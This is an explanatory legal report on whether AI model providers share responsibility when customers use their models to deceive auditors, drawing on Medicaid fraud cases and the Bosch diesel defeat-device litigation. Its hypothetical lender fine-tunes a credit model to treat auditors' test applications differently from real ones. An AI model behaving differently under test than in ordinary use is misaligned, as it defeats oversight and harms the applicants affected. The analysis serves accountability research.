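# Responsibility of AI model providers when their customers use the models to deceive auditors

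## What does it mean to deceive an auditor with someone else's model?

Many businesses now use AI models built by other firms for part of their work. Some of these businesses must also satisfy auditors, such as regulators, accountants and certification bodies. A business can deceive its auditors by having the model write false answers and records, or by arranging for an AI system to behave well under test and differently the rest of the time. The business is plainly responsible for the deception, but it is harder to say whether the firm that supplied the model is also partly responsible. No legislature or court has produced a body of law for this problem. The nearest rules cover makers of components, accomplices to fraud, sellers of tools for deception and, more recently, the general duties of AI companies.

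A *provider* is a firm that trains a general-purpose AI model (one that can do many different tasks, such as a language model) and supplies it to others. A *deployer* is any business that builds on or uses another firm's model. An *auditor* is anyone whose recognised task is to check a firm or its AI system. *Audit deception* means causing an auditor to form a false belief, either by making a system behave differently under test or by misreporting what it does.

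### The value chain

A sequence of firms called the value chain, which can be long, usually lies between the provider and the person an AI system finally affects. For *Mapping the AI Supply Chain* (2026), Cen, Gailmard and colleagues started from 36 large model providers and searched more than 13,000 public documents for links between organisations. They found about 9,700 organisations, or about 4,500 after dropping those that hardly appear. Chip makers and cloud companies are upstream of the provider, and application builders, business users and consumers are downstream. Many firms hold several positions. OpenAI, for example, trains models, supplies them to other companies and runs its own chatbot.

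Responsibility depends on who knows what along this chain. Reed, Austria and colleagues (2026) point out in *Regulating autonomous and agentic AI* that the firm that trains a model knows its limitations but does not know how others will use it. The business using the model understands that use best, but may not know the model's weaknesses. Reed and colleagues are mainly concerned with AI that acts in ways its user neither wanted nor expected, and they say there is no regulatory difficulty when the AI does what the user wanted.

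Audit deception is supposedly an easy case, at least as far as the user is concerned, because the model does exactly what the deployer wants. But the deployer, unlike the provider and the auditor, knows both the truth and the plan to deceive, and has every reason to hide them from the other two.

In the EU's AI Act, the main European statute on AI, "provider" can mean more than the company that supplies the model. The Act has separate rules for providers of general-purpose models and providers of AI *systems*, and a business that builds a system on a bought-in model and puts it to use under its own name can be a provider of that system. The Act uses "deployer" for whoever uses a system under its own authority, so a bank may be both provider and deployer. Gardhouse, Oueslati and Kolt (2026), in *Regulating AI Agents*, argue that the Act depends on clearly separating such roles, and that requiring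 the parties to disclose information to each other does not adequately address what they call the many-hands problem, where responsibility is split among many firms.

### Who does the auditing

Regulators have the strongest position because they can usually compel answers. In the EU, officials of the AI Office, the European Commission's AI regulator, may enter business premises to carry out inspections, according to PPC Land's *AI Office gains 5 daily penalty power over Google and Meta*. National authorities still supervise systems that financial institutions provide, so a bank would normally face a national regulator.

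Financial auditors examine a company's books and give an opinion on whether its published accounts are fair. Bias auditors test whether a system treats groups of people differently. New York City, for instance, requires such an audit for automated tools that employers use in hiring. Certification bodies check a firm against a published standard. Software companies commonly seek certification under ISO 27001, an international standard for information security, or a SOC 2 report, in which an accountant assesses how a company protects its customers' data. Safety evaluators, a newer group, test AI models for dangerous abilities or behaviour. They more often examine the provider's model than a customer's use of it.

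These auditors differ in their legal powers and in who pays them; the audited company usually pays its accountant or certifier. All of them can be deceived because they depend to some degree on material that the audited firm provides, whether documents, answers to questions or access to a system for testing.

### False reports and false behaviour

The older form of audit deception is false reporting, in which a firm tells the auditor something untrue or makes up records to support it. A language model makes forged documents faster to write and more plausible, but an auditor can still, in principle, compare them with evidence outside the firm's control, such as bank records or interviews with customers.

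In the other form, the auditor runs a genuine test and records a genuine result, but the system behaves differently during the test than in ordinary use. Nobody has to write anything false. The best-known example is the diesel scandal, in which carmakers sold vehicles whose software kept pollution low in the laboratory and let it rise on the road. An auditor deceived this way has stronger grounds for the false belief than one who only trusted a document, because the belief rests on the auditor's own measurement.

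A difference between the system an auditor tests and the one a company uses is not always deceptive. A company may give the auditor last month's version, or a copy without live customer data, and say so. Bad documents are not always deceptive either. In April 2026 the US Food and Drug Administration warned a small manufacturer, Purolea Cosmetics Lab, about drug specifications, procedures and production records that the company had produced with AI and without adequate quality control. Eglovitch (2026) reported in *FDA warns firm for inappropriate use of AI in drug manufacturing* that the agency's complaint was excessive reliance on AI. Similarly, according to *How to (not) use AI for GxP Inspection Responses*, the British medicines regulator does not mind whether companies use AI to draft written replies to its inspectors, so long as the replies are accurate and verifiable and someone with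 authority signs them off.

### A lender and its auditor

Suppose a lender uses an automated system to assess loan applications. An auditor checks for illegal discrimination by asking the lender written questions, requesting records and submitting test applications. The lender knows that its system treats one group of applicants worse than others without justification, but it wants to pass the audit anyway. It might try to deceive the auditor in four ways, and the model provider sees something different in each.

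1. **Prompting.** The lender asks a hosted model, one that runs on the provider's own computers, to write false answers to the auditor's questions. The model has no part in the credit decisions; it only writes. The request and the reply both pass through the provider's servers, so the provider can in principle read them, subject to what its contracts and storage rules allow. What it lacks is the truth. It has no access to the lender's real loan records, and a request for a clear, reassuring answer to an auditor looks much the same from an honest lender as from a dishonest one.

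2. **Fine-tuning on the provider's service.** Fine-tuning is the further training of an existing model on chosen examples to change how it behaves. Here the model is part of the credit system, and the lender uses the provider's own fine-tuning service to make it treat test applicants differently from real ones. The provider holds the training examples and the altered model, and it usually goes on running that model afterwards. It therefore has much more to inspect than in the prompting case, though it may still need to know how the lender's business works before the examples look suspicious.

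3. **Open weights.** The lender downloads model files that anyone can run and alter, and makes the same change on its own machines. The provider sees nothing of this. At most there may be a record of a download, and the provider cannot switch off a copy that has left its hands.

4. **Help from the provider's staff.** The lender hires the provider's engineers to customise the system. They read the specification, attend meetings and test the result. The lender may still give them an innocent explanation for what it wants, but people who build a feature are well placed to notice what it is for, and they can ask.

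In both the fine-tuning case and the open-weights case, the customer deceives the same auditor in the same way and harms the same applicants. The cases differ only in how much of the deception the provider can see. If responsibility depends on knowledge alone, a provider that releases its model files and looks no further is in a safer position than one that runs a service and could examine what customers upload, which is an uncomfortable result, though perhaps a defensible one.

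The provider's control also varies, and it doesn't always come with knowledge. A provider that hosts the model can close the lender's account at once but may not know it has a reason to. Reed and colleagues cite an argument by the legal scholars Henry Fraser and Nicolas Suzor that coherent accountability requires both knowledge and the ability to control. By that test, the provider's defense is weakest when its own staff did the work and strongest when the lender altered a downloaded copy.

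### What the provider knew, and what follows from it

Lawyers classify wrongdoers by state of mind, and many of the rules that might apply to a provider depend on it. These states of mind can be ranked in five levels.

*Purpose* ranks highest, and means that the provider wants the auditor deceived, perhaps because a large contract depends on the lender's passing. *Actual knowledge* ranks next. An engineer has it if she understands what the lender intends and carries on, without caring how the audit turns out. *Deliberate ignorance* ranks below that, and means avoiding confirmation of something one strongly suspects. A manager is deliberately ignorant if he hears that a customer's training data looks like an attempt to fool an audit and tells the team not to open the file. Many legal rules treat this as knowledge, since otherwise people could escape liability by choosing not to find out.

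The fourth rung is *"should have known"*. Nobody at the provider suspected anything, but a reasonably careful firm in its place would have. This is the territory of negligence, and most of the argument about it concerns how much checking is reasonable. On the bottom rung there is *none*: the provider neither knew nor could reasonably have found out. A rule that holds it liable even so imposes strict liability, that is, liability without fault. (Many systems of criminal law also recognise recklessness, the conscious running of an unjustified risk, which fits between deliberate ignorance and "should have known".)

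AI companies raise two complications. First, a provider with millions of users knows that some of them are committing fraud, just as a telephone company knows this about its customers. That is different from knowing that this lender is deceiving this auditor, and the provider's responsibility can depend heavily on which kind of knowledge a rule requires. Second, it can be unclear whether the company knows something at all, because a firm ordinarily knows things through its employees. If the lender's incriminating prompt sits in a log that no employee has read, it is doubtful that the provider has actual knowledge of it. If an automated filter has flagged the prompt and nobody has followed up, the case that the provider "should have known" is much stronger.

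How much fault a claimant or prosecutor must prove depends on the kind of responsibility at stake. To punish a provider under criminal law, the state must prove its case beyond reasonable doubt, and for fraud it normally has to show purpose or knowledge. In civil law an injured party, here perhaps a rejected applicant or an investor in the lender, sues for compensation on a lower standard of proof, and for some claims carelessness is enough. Regulatory responsibility comes with a firm's role, so an authority may fine the firm for failing to keep a record or assess a risk even if nobody suffered loss. Moral responsibility doesn't depend on a court and can differ from all three kinds of legal responsibility. A provider whose managers ignore obvious misuse may deserve blame even if it broke no law, and under strict liability a provider may owe money even if it isn't to blame.

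### Documented cases from 2025 and 2026

The clearest cases come from Minnesota, where two men from Philadelphia pleaded guilty to defrauding the state's Housing Stabilization Services programme. The programme paid firms through Medicaid, the public health insurance scheme for people on low incomes, to help people with disabilities find and keep housing. The men enrolled their businesses and billed for services that nobody had provided to about 230 people. When insurance companies asked for documentation, the men made up emails about their supposed clients and used ChatGPT, OpenAI's chatbot, to write fake client notes. The IRS's *Fraud tourists plead guilty to Minneapolis Medicaid fraud* (2026) puts the theft at about $3.5 million and describes the charges as the first in Minnesota for using AI to further a health care fraud scheme.

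Five months later, four more men, who ran Brilliant Minds Services, admitted much the same thing. They took about $2.2 million on behalf of some 350 people. According to the Justice Department's *Four Men Plead Guilty to $2M Minnesota Medicaid Fraud*, they fabricated records with ChatGPT when asked to support their claims. All six defendants pleaded guilty to wire fraud, which carries up to 20 years in prison.

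Both are prompting cases in which the deception involved false reporting. Neither announcement describes the prompts or what OpenAI could have seen. An honest caseworker might also ask a chatbot to draft notes about a client's search for housing, so the text alone may well not have revealed the men's deception.

It is also unclear how much difference the model made. ChatGPT probably saved the fraudsters time, but it did not give them the idea, since both schemes began in the first half of 2022, before it existed. In another prosecution over the same programme, the IRS relays an allegation, which does not mention AI, that the head of a firm told employees to write false service notes in case the state ever conducted an audit.

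*Landlord Uses AI-Generated Image to Fake Smoke Detector, Endangering Tenants* (2026), a machine-written entry in the OECD's register of AI incidents, records that a landlord in Leeds, England, used an AI-generated image to persuade the authorities that illegally sublet properties had smoke detectors. Council inspectors found out, and the landlord was convicted and fined.

The largest accusation, still unproved, is against Delve, a start-up that sells software for obtaining security certifications. In March 2026 an anonymous whistleblower writing as DeepDelver alleged in *Delve* that the company invented its customers' evidence, including records of board meetings and tests that never happened, and in effect wrote the auditors' conclusions for them. Delve denies the allegations, which IANS summarised in *Delve Allegations Expose Weak Points in Modern Compliance* (2026). The accountant Blake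 Oliver, who had not verified the allegations, wrote in *SOC 2 as a Service or a Scam* that they would amount to brazen assurance fraud if they held up. It is unclear whether a language model wrote any of the material, and DeepDelver complains that the product contained little real AI. If the allegations are true, Delve seems more like a firm that sold ready-made deception than the provider of a general-purpose model.

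An AI company can also deceive its auditors without using a model. Debevoise's *DOJ Signals AI Prosecution Priorities with Charges Against AI Technology Company Executives* (2026) recounts US prosecutors' allegations that executives of iLearningEngines misled its auditors and investors, and that sham customers and contracts accounted for at least 90% of its reported revenue. Nothing in that account suggests that anyone used a model to do this.

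None of these cases is known to have led to a claim against a model's provider, and none involves a system that behaved differently when tested. The fullest record of how the law treats a supplier in that kind of deception still comes from the car industry.

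## What did Bosch do, and what did it cost?

Robert Bosch GmbH, a German engineering group, supplied the engine computers in the diesel cars that Volkswagen rigged to pass US emissions tests. Bosch's position was like the model provider's, and Volkswagen's was like the lender's. The auditors were the US Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) and the California Air Resources Board (CARB), which must certify a new car before anyone can sell it in their territory. Volkswagen admitted the fraud and pleaded guilty to three felonies in 2017. No US court has tried Bosch. Most of the detail about its role comes from people who sued it, and it settled most of their claims without admitting anything.

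### From noise control to defeat device

Around 2006 Volkswagen began developing diesel cars to sell to environmentally minded Americans. Diesel engines use less fuel than petrol engines but have historically produced more nitrogen oxides, which contribute to smog and lung disease. The US District Court for the Northern District of California recounted what happened next in its *Order Denying Bosch's Motion to Dismiss* (2017), relying partly on facts Volkswagen had admitted. Volkswagen's engineers realised they could not meet the US limits within their budget and design constraints. The company then decided to install software that recognised an emissions test and weakened the pollution controls the rest of the time. On the road the cars emitted up to 40 times the legal limit of nitrogen oxides.

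The software ran on the EDC17, a computer that Bosch designed and made to manage the engine and its pollution controls. The court called it "not inherently a tool for deceit". Many carmakers with modern diesel engines use it and can customise it heavily. Nobody disputed that someone had modified it to cheat in Volkswagen's cars, but the parties disagreed about how much Bosch had to do with that.

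The California Attorney General's *Complaint for Permanent Injunction, Abatement, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed against Bosch in 2022, distinguishes two kinds of customisation, programming and calibration. Programming means writing the code, which Bosch did to each carmaker's requirements, on top of its own base software. Calibration means choosing values for the many variables in the code, such as the temperature at which a function switches on. The same function can therefore be harmless with one set of values and illegal with another, so a supplier can argue that it wrote the code and the customer did the cheating.

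The idea for the software apparently came from Audi, a Volkswagen subsidiary. According to the Volkswagen dealers who sued Bosch, Audi's engineers had fixed a noise problem in European diesels by injecting extra fuel, and they used software to stop the extra injection during emissions tests. They called this software the "acoustic function". Volkswagen then adapted it for its American cars.

US regulators call software of this kind a *defeat device*. Engine software routinely adjusts pollution controls according to temperature, speed and other conditions, and a carmaker must disclose each such feature when it applies for certification. A feature is a defeat device only if it makes the controls less effective in ordinary driving and none of four exceptions applies. One exception covers features that protect the engine from damage. A Bosch programmer asked to reduce the controls at high temperatures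 would therefore need to know the reason to tell whether the request was legitimate. A request to reduce them whenever the car is not being tested is much harder to explain.

### What Bosch is said to have known

Soon after the scandal broke in September 2015, the German newspaper *Bild am Sonntag* reported that Bosch had warned Volkswagen in 2007 that it would be illegal to use the software in cars on the road. American car owners later described a letter of 2 June 2008 in which Bosch asked Volkswagen for an indemnity, a promise to cover any liability Bosch might incur. According to the owners, Bosch used the words "defeat device" in the letter and acknowledged that US law prohibited one.

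Suppliers often ask for indemnities, and a company that warns its customer has behaved better than one that keeps quiet. But if the owners described the letter correctly, Bosch had already used the correct legal term for the problem, and it went on supplying the computers for another seven years. That looks like actual knowledge. It doesn't show that Bosch wanted the regulators deceived, and asking for an indemnity suggests that it was worried about the consequences. No trial tested the letter or Bosch's explanation of it.

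California also alleged that Bosch understood Volkswagen would probably use the software illegally, but maintained that it could not be legally responsible as long as the customer did the final calibration. The state further accused Bosch of agreeing to remove references to the illegal functions from its formal software documentation. If true, the second accusation is more damaging, because a supplier may honestly misjudge the limits of its legal responsibility, but it is hard to think of an honest reason for leaving those functions out of the documentation.

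The complaint also covers Fiat Chrysler, another Bosch customer, which sold about 14,000 of the affected diesel vehicles in California, compared with Volkswagen's 87,000. The California Attorney General alleged that some Bosch employees told colleagues, managers and Fiat Chrysler itself that certain functions had to be disclosed or were illegal. Bosch kept supplying the functions, understanding that Fiat Chrysler would not disclose them. It also prepared some of the documents that Fiat Chrysler submitted to CARB about the cars' diagnostic systems. An AI provider would be in a similar position if its engineers had objected to the lender's training data and its managers had kept the account open.

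These remain accusations, and the state hedged some of them. In some places it alleged that Bosch "knew", and in others that Bosch "knew or should have known". The second claim is much easier to prove and is enough under some of the laws the state relied on.

### More than a parts supplier

The fullest judicial discussion of Bosch's role came in the dealers' lawsuit. The dealers sued under the Racketeer Influenced and Corrupt Organizations Act (RICO), a US statute written to fight organised crime that also lets private parties sue over a pattern of fraud and collect three times their losses. Bosch asked Judge Charles Breyer to dismiss the case, arguing that it had innocently supplied a product that Volkswagen misused. Breyer refused on 30 October 2017. At that stage a judge must take the claimants' factual allegations as true, so he decided only that the dealers had a plausible case.

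Breyer's main reason was that if Bosch controlled every modification to the EDC17, it must have known about and approved the ones that turned the computer into a defeat device. Under a 2005 contract, Bosch kept control of the software, tested it, and made any changes needed to fit in Volkswagen's own modules. Volkswagen could not install a module without Bosch's written approval. The dealers also alleged that Bosch normally locked the computer so that customers could not make significant changes themselves, and that a spreadsheet tracking Bosch's work for Volkswagen had 8,565 entries from hundreds of its employees.

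Control also mattered because liability under this part of RICO requires the defendant to have had some part in directing the fraudulent enterprise. A company that merely performs services for the enterprise, or fails to stop its crimes, does not meet that requirement. In the judge's view, Bosch did, because its right of final approval gave it the last word on whether the defeat device went into the cars.

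A responsible supplier might insist on a right to approve changes, yet here that right helped expose Bosch to a claim for triple damages. If Bosch had sold an unlocked computer and left Volkswagen to program it, the dealers would have had a much weaker case. AI providers face the same choice when they decide whether to run fine-tuning on their own service or release open weights.

The other evidence that Bosch knew was more mixed. In November 2006 a Volkswagen software designer complained in an email to a senior colleague that the acoustic function did not yet meet the requirement of "nondiscoverability", and mentioned that a sheet describing its planned expansion had gone to Bosch. Breyer inferred that Volkswagen had asked Bosch to build the function and perhaps to help hide it. That inference is fair, but the email was between two Volkswagen employees and does not show what the sheet told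 Bosch. An email from 2014 concerned petrol engines and, as Breyer conceded, did not directly connect Bosch with the diesel device.

The judge had less trouble with intent. Nobody in the litigation had suggested a lawful purpose for software that in effect switches pollution controls on or off according to whether a test is under way. If Bosch knew what the function did, it was reasonable to infer that Bosch meant to take part in the fraud. (He also counted Bosch's promotion of "clean diesel" as evidence of intent, including a two-day event in Sacramento where Volkswagen's cars were shown to lawmakers, journalists and regulators.) The inference from knowledge to intent depends on the product having no innocent use. It would apply fairly well to a credit model trained to treat an auditor's test applications differently from real ones, but not to a request for a reassuring letter, which thousands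 of honest customers might also make.

Bosch also argued that the dealers would have suffered the same harm without it, since Volkswagen could have gone to another supplier. Breyer rejected this as speculation, because the dealers had named no other supplier and had called the EDC17 integral to Volkswagen's diesel strategy. The argument might be stronger for an AI provider with several close competitors.

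The dealers had sued both Bosch's German parent and its American subsidiary, and often couldn't say which had done a particular thing. The US District Court for the Northern District of California allowed them to treat the two companies together, because employees of both worked in one diesel division and did not commonly divide themselves by company. What those employees knew and did could therefore count against both companies. This means a large supplier cannot always avoid responsibility by spreading a project over several subsidiaries.

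### Why the racketeering claims failed

The dealers lost two years later, for reasons that had little to do with Bosch's conduct. They had already settled with Volkswagen for about $1.2 billion, and they argued that this covered their losses once and that Bosch owed the rest of the triple damages. On 6 December 2019 Breyer granted summary judgment to Bosch, ruling that the evidence left nothing for a jury to decide. Bosch's own law firm, Cleary Gottlieb, reported in *Bosch Wins Summary Judgment in VW Dealers Class Action* (2019) that the dealers had claimed more than a billion dollars but had not rebutted evidence that Volkswagen's order to stop selling the cars caused them no direct loss. Mealey's (2019), a legal news service, also reported that the dealers lost because they had failed to prove any damages that the law allowed them to recover.

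In January 2021 the Ninth Circuit, a federal appeals court, upheld the result. Bloomberg Law's *Bosch’s Win Affirmed in VW Dealers’ Diesel Emissions Suit* (2021) quotes the court's explanation that the real cause of the dealers' lost sales was "the fraud’s discovery, not the fraud itself". In 2017 Breyer had thought the chain from fraud to stop-sale order to unsold cars was direct enough. The appeals court's view is a serious obstacle for anyone in the dealers' position, because a successful audit deception often causes bystanders no loss until somebody exposes it. An investor in the lender, for example, might lose money only after the exposure. Applicants whom the lender wrongly rejected would be better placed, since the deception harmed them before anyone discovered it. The ruling concerns RICO's strict test of causation, and courts may treat such losses differently in other kinds of fraud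 claim.

Buyers of General Motors (GM) diesels brought similar claims against GM and Bosch in Michigan. *Order Denying Motions to Dismiss* (2018), from the US District Court for the Eastern District of Michigan, describes one group's allegation that their Silverado and Sierra trucks reduced their pollution controls above 86°F and below 68°F, the limits of the official test range, and after a few minutes at a steady speed. The buyers said the temperature functions alone put emissions at 2.1 to 5.8 times the standard for roughly two-thirds of the miles driven. Against Bosch, they relied partly on the presence of an EDC17 in almost all the diesel models accused of cheating in the United States. This is rather weak evidence, because Bosch sold the computer widely, and a popular component will turn up in many products that cheat as well as many that don't.

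The truck buyers' claims survived in February 2018, but the racketeering claims later failed. Federal courts generally restrict such suits to people who bought directly from the wrongdoer, and these consumers in Michigan had bought from dealers. Another federal appeals court, the Sixth Circuit, ruled this way in *Andrei Fenner v. General Motors, LLC* (Moore, 2024). The Volkswagen dealers had bought directly but lost because they could not prove a recoverable loss, so neither result depended on whether Bosch had helped anyone cheat.

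The truck buyers' state-law fraud claims are still pending, but they face an obstacle that did not arise with Volkswagen. GM had given the EPA detailed disclosures about its emissions software, and the agency had certified the vehicles. The district court dismissed the claims in 2023, holding that a jury could not second-guess the EPA. Moore and a second judge reinstated them. The third judge on the panel, Raymond Kethledge, dissented in part, but was bound by the decision when a case about the Chevrolet Cruze came up the following year. Kethledge (2025), in *Counts v. General Motors, LLC*, sent that case back to the district court, allowing the claims to proceed only if no step in the argument challenges an EPA decision and the evidence does not depend on the agency's standards. Bosch had agreed to a preliminary settlement with the Cruze owners but later terminated it, and the court refused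 to revive it.

Mealey's reported in January 2026 that the district judge had reopened both cases (*Mich. Federal Judge Reopens Car Emissions Suits After Remand From 6th Circuit*, 2026). A decade after the first complaint, GM's customers were still arguing about whether they could bring the claim. If a federal regulator has examined and approved a product, other people may be unable to sue on the basis that the regulator was fooled, at least until the regulator itself says so. This rule comes from the supremacy of federal law over state law, so it would not protect a supplier in the same way if the deceived auditor were a private accountant.

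### What Bosch paid

Bosch paid far more in settlements than it ever lost in court.

| Date | Paid to | Amount | Legal basis | Fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2017 | US owners of Volkswagen-group diesels, and dealers who resold them | $327.5 million | Civil racketeering and consumer-protection claims | No admission |
| January 2019 | New York and 49 other states and territories | $98.7 million | State environmental and consumer-protection law | No admission |
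| 2019 | US owners of Fiat Chrysler diesels | $27.5 million | Civil claims over similar software | No admission |
| May 2019 | Stuttgart public prosecutor | €90 million | German administrative offence of negligent supervision | Fine accepted by Bosch |
| November 2022 | California | $25 million | State environmental, nuisance and consumer-protection law | Liability expressly denied |

Bosch agreed to pay $327.5 million to settle the class action, and a federal judge approved the deal in the US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order Granting Final Approval of the Bosch Class Action Settlement*. The amount sometimes appears as $275.5 million, including in the Supreme Court of the State of New York's *Civil Consent Order and Judgment* (2019), which describes it as compensation for the class members. The $52 million difference is most likely lawyers' fees and costs, which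 normally come out of such a fund before members are paid.

Bosch paid the states $98.7 million and the National Association of Attorneys General a further $5 million, partly to cover the cost of the investigation. According to Bosch, the $98.7 million was more than all its revenue from selling engine computers to Volkswagen and Fiat Chrysler for the cars concerned, and several times its profit on them. By that account, Bosch's US payments, about $484 million in total, were several times that revenue. But Volkswagen's settlement with its own dealers was more than twice as large as Bosch's US total.

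California, which had not joined the other states, relied on several laws. Its health and safety code prohibits selling uncertified cars or assisting in their sale. California described one of those sections as a strict-liability law, but still alleged that Bosch knew or should have known. (The federal Clean Air Act has a separate ban on parts made to defeat emissions controls, with its own knowledge test.) In the California Attorney General's *Stipulation for Entry of Final Judgment and Permanent Injunction*, which settled the case, the parties recorded that California did not concede that knowledge was a required element of any claim, apparently because the state wanted to preserve the strict-liability argument for future cases.

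The German fine is the closest thing to an official finding against Bosch, because Bosch accepted it and did not appeal. The Stuttgart prosecutor found that from 2008 Bosch had supplied carmakers with about 17 million engine computers whose software was partly illegal. Of the €90 million fine, only €2 million was punishment. The other €88 million took away Bosch's economic benefit, about €5 per computer. The prosecutor also concluded that the initiative for the illegal functions had come from the carmakers.

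Negligent supervision is a modest accusation beside racketeering. Under German law, the managers of a business commit this offence if they carelessly fail to supervise it and proper supervision would have prevented an employee's violation or made it much harder. The authorities don't have to show that the managers knew about the violation. (Whether Bosch also owed money to German car buyers as an accomplice was a separate question, on which the Federal Court of Justice has ruled.)

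### IAV and Continental

Another supplier, IAV, a Berlin engineering company partly owned by Volkswagen, helped design the defeat device software itself. In December 2018 the US Justice Department announced that IAV would plead guilty to a criminal conspiracy, pay a $35 million fine, and accept two years of probation and an outside compliance monitor. According to the department, an IAV employee agreed in 2006 to help with the design, and by 2008 a manager knew what the software was for and told staff to continue. The department limited the fine to what IAV could pay without endangering its survival.

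IAV paid much less than Bosch but, unlike Bosch, was convicted of a crime. The size of a payment is a poor guide to blame because it also reflects how many cars and claimants were involved and how much money the supplier had. The clearest difference is that IAV admitted that a manager knew about the cheating. Bosch faced similar accusations but never conceded them, and no US prosecutor took them to trial.

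Continental, a German parts maker, had also supplied engine computers through its former engine business. In April 2024 prosecutors in Hanover fined it €100 million for negligently breaching its duty of supervision. As with Bosch, German prosecutors penalised the company for how it supervised its own staff, so they did not have to prove that the company itself had joined in the carmaker's fraud.

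### The rules Bosch agreed to follow

Courts in New York and California issued consent judgments, which are orders made with both sides' agreement. The judgments require Bosch to pay and set out how it must handle customers who may be trying to cheat. They are probably the most detailed instructions any authority has given a supplier on this subject.

Both judgments forbid Bosch to develop or calibrate a software function, or to help a carmaker do so, when Bosch *knows* that the function works as an illegal defeat device or that the carmaker intends to use it as one. Bosch also must not help a carmaker tell a regulator that a car complies when Bosch knows the car does not. "Knows" includes deliberate ignorance, but carelessness alone would not break these prohibitions.

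The judgments then require a procedure for finding out:

1. **Assess the request.** When a carmaker asks for new or revised emissions software, Bosch must work out whether the carmaker means to use it as a defeat device. It must look in particular for functions that may make the controls work differently in testing and in normal driving, or that optimise them only under test conditions.
2. **Keep a record.** Bosch must keep its conclusions for five years. In California it must keep the requests as well.
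3. **Raise the concern.** If Bosch is worried that a request involves a defeat device, it must tell the carmaker and discuss the matter before finishing the work.
4. **Get senior approval.** At least two sufficiently experienced and senior employees must then approve the work before Bosch completes it. They must consult a compliance or legal representative and, if necessary, a technical expert.
5. **Notify the authorities.** If Bosch concludes after those discussions that the carmaker has used its product as an illegal defeat device, it must report this. Under the New York judgment it reports to the EPA and CARB, with no stated deadline. Under California's it reports to the state's Attorney General and CARB within 30 days, and the duty also covers a carmaker that *will* use the product that way.

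Bosch must also train its software developers, protect employees who report problems, and maintain a compliance department that answers to its management board. California went further. Bosch must document any new or changed function that it knows can detect an emissions test, if the software is for a US car and likely to appear in a filing with CARB. It must also run a reporting system that outsiders can use, and for five years an officer or director must certify its compliance under penalty of perjury. The duty to document test detection is probably the most useful addition, because it doesn't depend on what the carmaker intends. It also addresses the accusation that Bosch had left such functions out of its documentation.

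The last step of the procedure has a weak point, because the duty to report applies when Bosch "concludes" something and neither judgment defines that word. The judgments do define "knows", the word used in the prohibitions, to include deliberate ignorance. A company could discuss its concerns with a customer at length, never quite reach a conclusion, and say that it had nothing to report. It would still have to keep records, which an investigator could read later.

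This procedure suits a supplier that writes software to order. Bosch receives a specification, and can often tell from it alone that a function depends on whether a test is under way. Bosch's position most closely resembles that of a model provider whose engineers the lender hires to help it cheat. It is also fairly close to that of a provider whose fine-tuning service receives the lender's training data. The procedure helps much less when the lender asks a hosted model to draft a false answer. If the lender alters a downloaded copy of the model, there is no request for anyone to assess.

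### What later courts can take from this

Very little of this binds another court. The settlements and consent judgments bind only Bosch and the other parties that signed them, and the New York and California courts entered their judgments without trying any issue of fact or law. A regulator or a cautious AI company might copy the conduct rules, but the rules impose no duty on other suppliers. The German fines are based on prosecutors' findings that the companies chose not to contest in court, and IAV was convicted on its own plea.

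Breyer's 2017 order carries more weight as reasoning. It is the best available authority for arguing that a supplier who controls a customer's modifications may have taken part in the customer's fraud. But it is one trial judge's order, written at a stage when he had to assume the dealers' allegations were true, and other judges are free to disagree. He did not hold that Bosch knew about the defeat device, and because he entered judgment against the dealers in 2019, no jury decided that question in their case.

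The Sixth Circuit's decisions bind federal trial courts in Michigan, Ohio, Kentucky and Tennessee. They settle who may bring a civil racketeering claim there and when a claim about emissions intrudes on the EPA's authority. Neither decides how much a supplier must know or do before it shares responsibility for a customer's deception.

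## When does the maker of a component answer for the finished product?

The diesel cases were mostly about fraud, so the parties fought over what Bosch knew. Product liability is often strict, so the maker's knowledge matters much less. Its rules on components are the relevant ones for a model provider, because a model often reaches the public inside a product that another firm designed.

### The American rule

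Product liability in the United States is mainly state law. Courts often borrow their wording from the *Restatement (Third) of Torts: Products Liability*, a summary of the law from the American Law Institute, a private body of judges, lawyers and academics. Under section 5, the seller of a component is liable for harm to people or property in two situations:

1. The component is itself defective, and the defect causes the harm.
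2. The component is sound, but the seller *substantially participated* in integrating it into the design of the finished product, the integration made that product defective, and the defect caused the harm.

The maker of a sound component generally isn't liable for someone else's bad design. Justia's *CACI No. 1208. Component Parts Rule*, a standard jury instruction, shows that California follows the same rule.

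Tennessee adopted section 5 after an accident in a microwave-oven factory in Memphis. McArthur Davis worked on a line of metal presses made by Komatsu. Each press had a "light curtain", an infrared beam that stopped the line if anything broke it. But the factory's layout put a robot inside the beam of the last press, so the line could run only with that curtain switched off. Davis reached in to clear scrap, a colleague restarted the line, and the press crushed his hand. Davis's own expert criticised the line as a whole, not the press by itself. A federal trial court ruled for Komatsu, and the appeals court asked the Supreme Court of Tennessee what the state's law was. That court endorsed the rule in *McArthur Davis v. Komatsu America Industries Corporation, et al* (2001) without deciding who should win.

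The maker of a component isn't liable for a dangerous finished product if its own part is sound and it stays out of the design. Courts have reasoned that without this rule, parts makers would have to hire experts to check machines they had no hand in designing, and the main benefit would be to give claimants "an additional pocket" to collect from. The Supreme Court of Tennessee described a case in which a worker fell into the open pit around a furnace. The furnace's maker wasn't liable, even though it had known how the customer planned to install the furnace. So knowing about a customer's dangerous plan doesn't by itself make a supplier liable.

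The judges' reasoning suits a company selling steel or electric motors, which can't follow every use of what it sells. A general-purpose model has even more uses than steel, but a provider that hosts its model can still monitor how it is used after the sale, and more easily than the judges assumed a parts maker could. The comparison with steel is much closer for models with open weights.

### Participation and the customer's specification

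The official comment to section 5 gives examples of substantial participation. The customer may invite the supplier to design a part specifically for the finished product, or to help change the product so that the part fits. The supplier may also play a large role in choosing which component to use. Designing a part to the buyer's specification is not enough by itself, and neither is giving technical services or advice about the part.

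The difference between designing a part for a particular product and designing it to the buyer's specification can be slight. The distinction seems to depend on who made the design decisions. A supplier that, like Bosch, customises its product heavily and keeps a right to approve changes would have trouble claiming that it merely followed the buyer's specification.

German courts have considered a similar defence in contract disputes, including one that the law firm reuschlaw describes in *Haftungsrechtliche Verantwortlichkeit für Kundenvorgaben aus Sicht eines Automotivezulieferers* (2025). A supplier made a plastic coolant outlet from a carmaker's drawing, which required a flange with two bolt holes. The outlets leaked, engines failed, and the carmaker claimed millions. In October 2019 the Stuttgart regional court held that a supplier is not liable for faults that result from the customer's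 binding instructions, unless the supplier could recognise the error and did not point it out. That exception did not apply because the carmaker was highly expert, knew far more about the whole design, and had not chosen something plainly wrong. Reuschlaw cautions that higher courts may disagree.

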